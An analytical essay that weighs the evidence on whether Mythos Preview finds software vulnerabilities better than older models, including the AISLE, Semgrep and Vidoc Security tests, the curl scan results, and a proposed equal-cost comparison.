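The most widely cited challenge to Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised to small, cheap models, most with public weights. All eight models found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another got most of the way, and one rated the code as robust.

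Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model. But he had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing the right function, and he says he wasn't testing whether the models could search a whole project by themselves. He also asked the models only to describe how they would approach an exploit, not to build or run one, and he accepts that Mythos Preview may be better than other models at exploits.

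Two days after publication, Fort added a test that a reader had suggested. He gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, to see whether they would recognise that it was now safe. They reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. In a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model with that false alarm rate would flag about 6,700 harmless functions along with the flaw. The real rate would probably be lower, because ordinary functions look less suspicious than a newly repaired one, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms.

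Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much isolating the code had helped. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave the whole file containing each flaw to five models available in April, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None found either flaw reliably. When Semgrep gave them only the vulnerable function, most did much better. Semgrep also objected that AISLE's prompts had described how the flaws worked.

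Then Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* got the opposite result with two of the same models. In Vidoc Security's scaffold, the model first reads the file and plans how to divide it up. A separate agent then examines each section and can look at other files to check its suspicions. Nobody tells the agents where in the file the flaw is. The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the method mattered:

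| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file, simple request (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Only the flawed function (Semgrep) | 8 of 8, in part | 1 of 8 in full, 7 in part |
| Whole file, divided by the model (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row counts only the model's main finding. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after giving a wrong answer. On the whole OpenBSD file, it blamed the wrong function in all eight attempts, so different marking can't explain those results.

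Opus 4.6 went from never finding the OpenBSD flaw to finding it every time because the scaffold changed. If Semgrep had published the first result and then tested Mythos Preview with Vidoc Security's scaffold, the new model would have got the credit for the whole improvement.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could find at least some of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase its successor, but it doesn't show that the two models are equal. With the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 made only partial progress toward finding two other publicised flaws, and GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts. Vidoc Security, which has its own product to sell, also knew in advance which files to examine.

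That last advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's scaffold also points each copy of the model at one file. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file, so examining a thousand files would cost at most $30,000, which is not wildly more than Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost. But Vidoc Security chose its files because they contained serious flaws, and most of the files in a full search would not. Its experiment therefore can't show how many false alarms a person would have to check in a full search.

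### Curl and the effect of spending

Reports of serious vulnerabilities rose sharply after the announcement. Across 21 organisations, Epoch AI found that the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher, though it saw no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Neither company was a neutral judge, because both were Glasswing partners with free credits.

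But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20 a run, and at that price $100 million would pay for at least five million runs. The May figure is about 3.6 times the 2025 level. If findings rise in proportion to the number of runs, 3.6 times as much searching with an older model would have produced the same spike. Later runs would probably find less than earlier ones, so it might take ten times as much searching, but companies that had barely searched with AI before could easily have increased their effort tenfold. The spike shows that AI systems were finding many real flaws, but we can't tell from it which model was responsible.

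The best-known disappointing result for Mythos Preview came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed up for access but never received it, and eventually someone else scanned the code for him. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five confirmed vulnerabilities. His team agreed with one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and the fifth an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl in less than a year, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing.

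His account is valuable because he had no security product to promote and knew the code better than anyone. But it covers only one scan of one unusually well-tested program. Epoch AI took it as a sign that older tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there, but a single scan may not show the limit of the model's ability.

Curl turned out to have many flaws left. In June, its developers fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release. AISLE (2026) claimed credit for six, including one that had been in the code for 25 years and that the May scan had therefore missed. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 more for the release due in October, one of them of high severity. By November, the total for the year was 81.

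Many researchers using different systems found those flaws over several months, while Mythos Preview had one scan, so the results don't show that the older tools are better. AISLE's comparison of its own six vulnerabilities with the one credited to researchers using Anthropic's models is also inconclusive, because nobody knows how hard each group looked. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, but the later findings show that there were more to find.

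In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The curl team had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so some reports it rejected in November might have passed in May. Stenberg also didn't think Anthropic had said exactly which model the service uses. The two scans therefore can't show whether Anthropic's models improved at this task between May and November.

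In his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg says the flood of high-quality reports from outside researchers began around March, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Most of the people sending them had no access to Glasswing, and Stenberg says researchers were already using AI extensively. For curl, at least, a good part of the rise seems to have come from people learning to use models they already had.

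### The comparison that is still missing

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports an August test in which Mythos did worse than an earlier model. The test used four codebases with 144 known flaws of one kind, which let a user reach another person's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and ranked 15th out of 17 configurations. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 23.5%, and its reports were correct as often as those from Mythos.

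But Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a standard prompt. Semgrep also marked Mythos's answers by a different method. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst, a bigger difference than any between Mythos and another model in the ranking. Semgrep acknowledges it couldn't separate the model's effect from the harness's. It also calls the model only "Mythos", and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the result may not be about Mythos Preview.

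Anthropic's crash tests on open-source programs provide better evidence. In a version that Epoch AI cites from the Mythos 5 system card, Opus 4.8 triggered a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were roughly double Opus 4.8's. Epoch AI considers this the closest thing to an unsaturated test of finding vulnerabilities, although it partly measures exploitation too. Together with the earlier comparison with Opus 4.6, these results suggest that Mythos Preview was somewhat better at finding flaws, with no sign of a leap like the one in exploits.

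Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage may lie in sorting real flaws from false ones, since a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real. This could matter as much to defenders as finding more flaws. If each report takes two hours to check, confirming 100 real flaws takes 2,000 hours when nine in ten reports are false, but about 220 hours when only one in ten is.

None of these tests gave an older model the same scaffold and budget as Mythos Preview and let it search whole codebases. Anthropic could do this with the versions of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, a widely used video library, from before the fixes. It would run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview through its own scaffold, and experts who didn't know which model had written which report would count the distinct serious flaws and the false alarms. Repeating the runs with Vidoc Security's scaffold would allow a comparison of the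 scaffolds as well as the models.

Testers should compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 at equal cost and at equal token counts, and report both results. Mythos Preview costs several times as much per token, so equal spending gives Opus 4.6 many more attempts, while equal token counts make Opus 4.6 much cheaper to run. A defender with a fixed budget mostly needs the equal-cost comparison, but the equal-token comparison is more informative about the models themselves.

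Suppose $20,000 of searching with Mythos Preview finds 40 serious flaws in OpenBSD. If the same money spent on Opus 4.6 finds 35, then Glasswing's results came mostly from paying for a large search, and anyone with access to Opus 4.6 could have had most of them months earlier. If Opus 4.6 finds five, the jump in finding vulnerabilities was also real.
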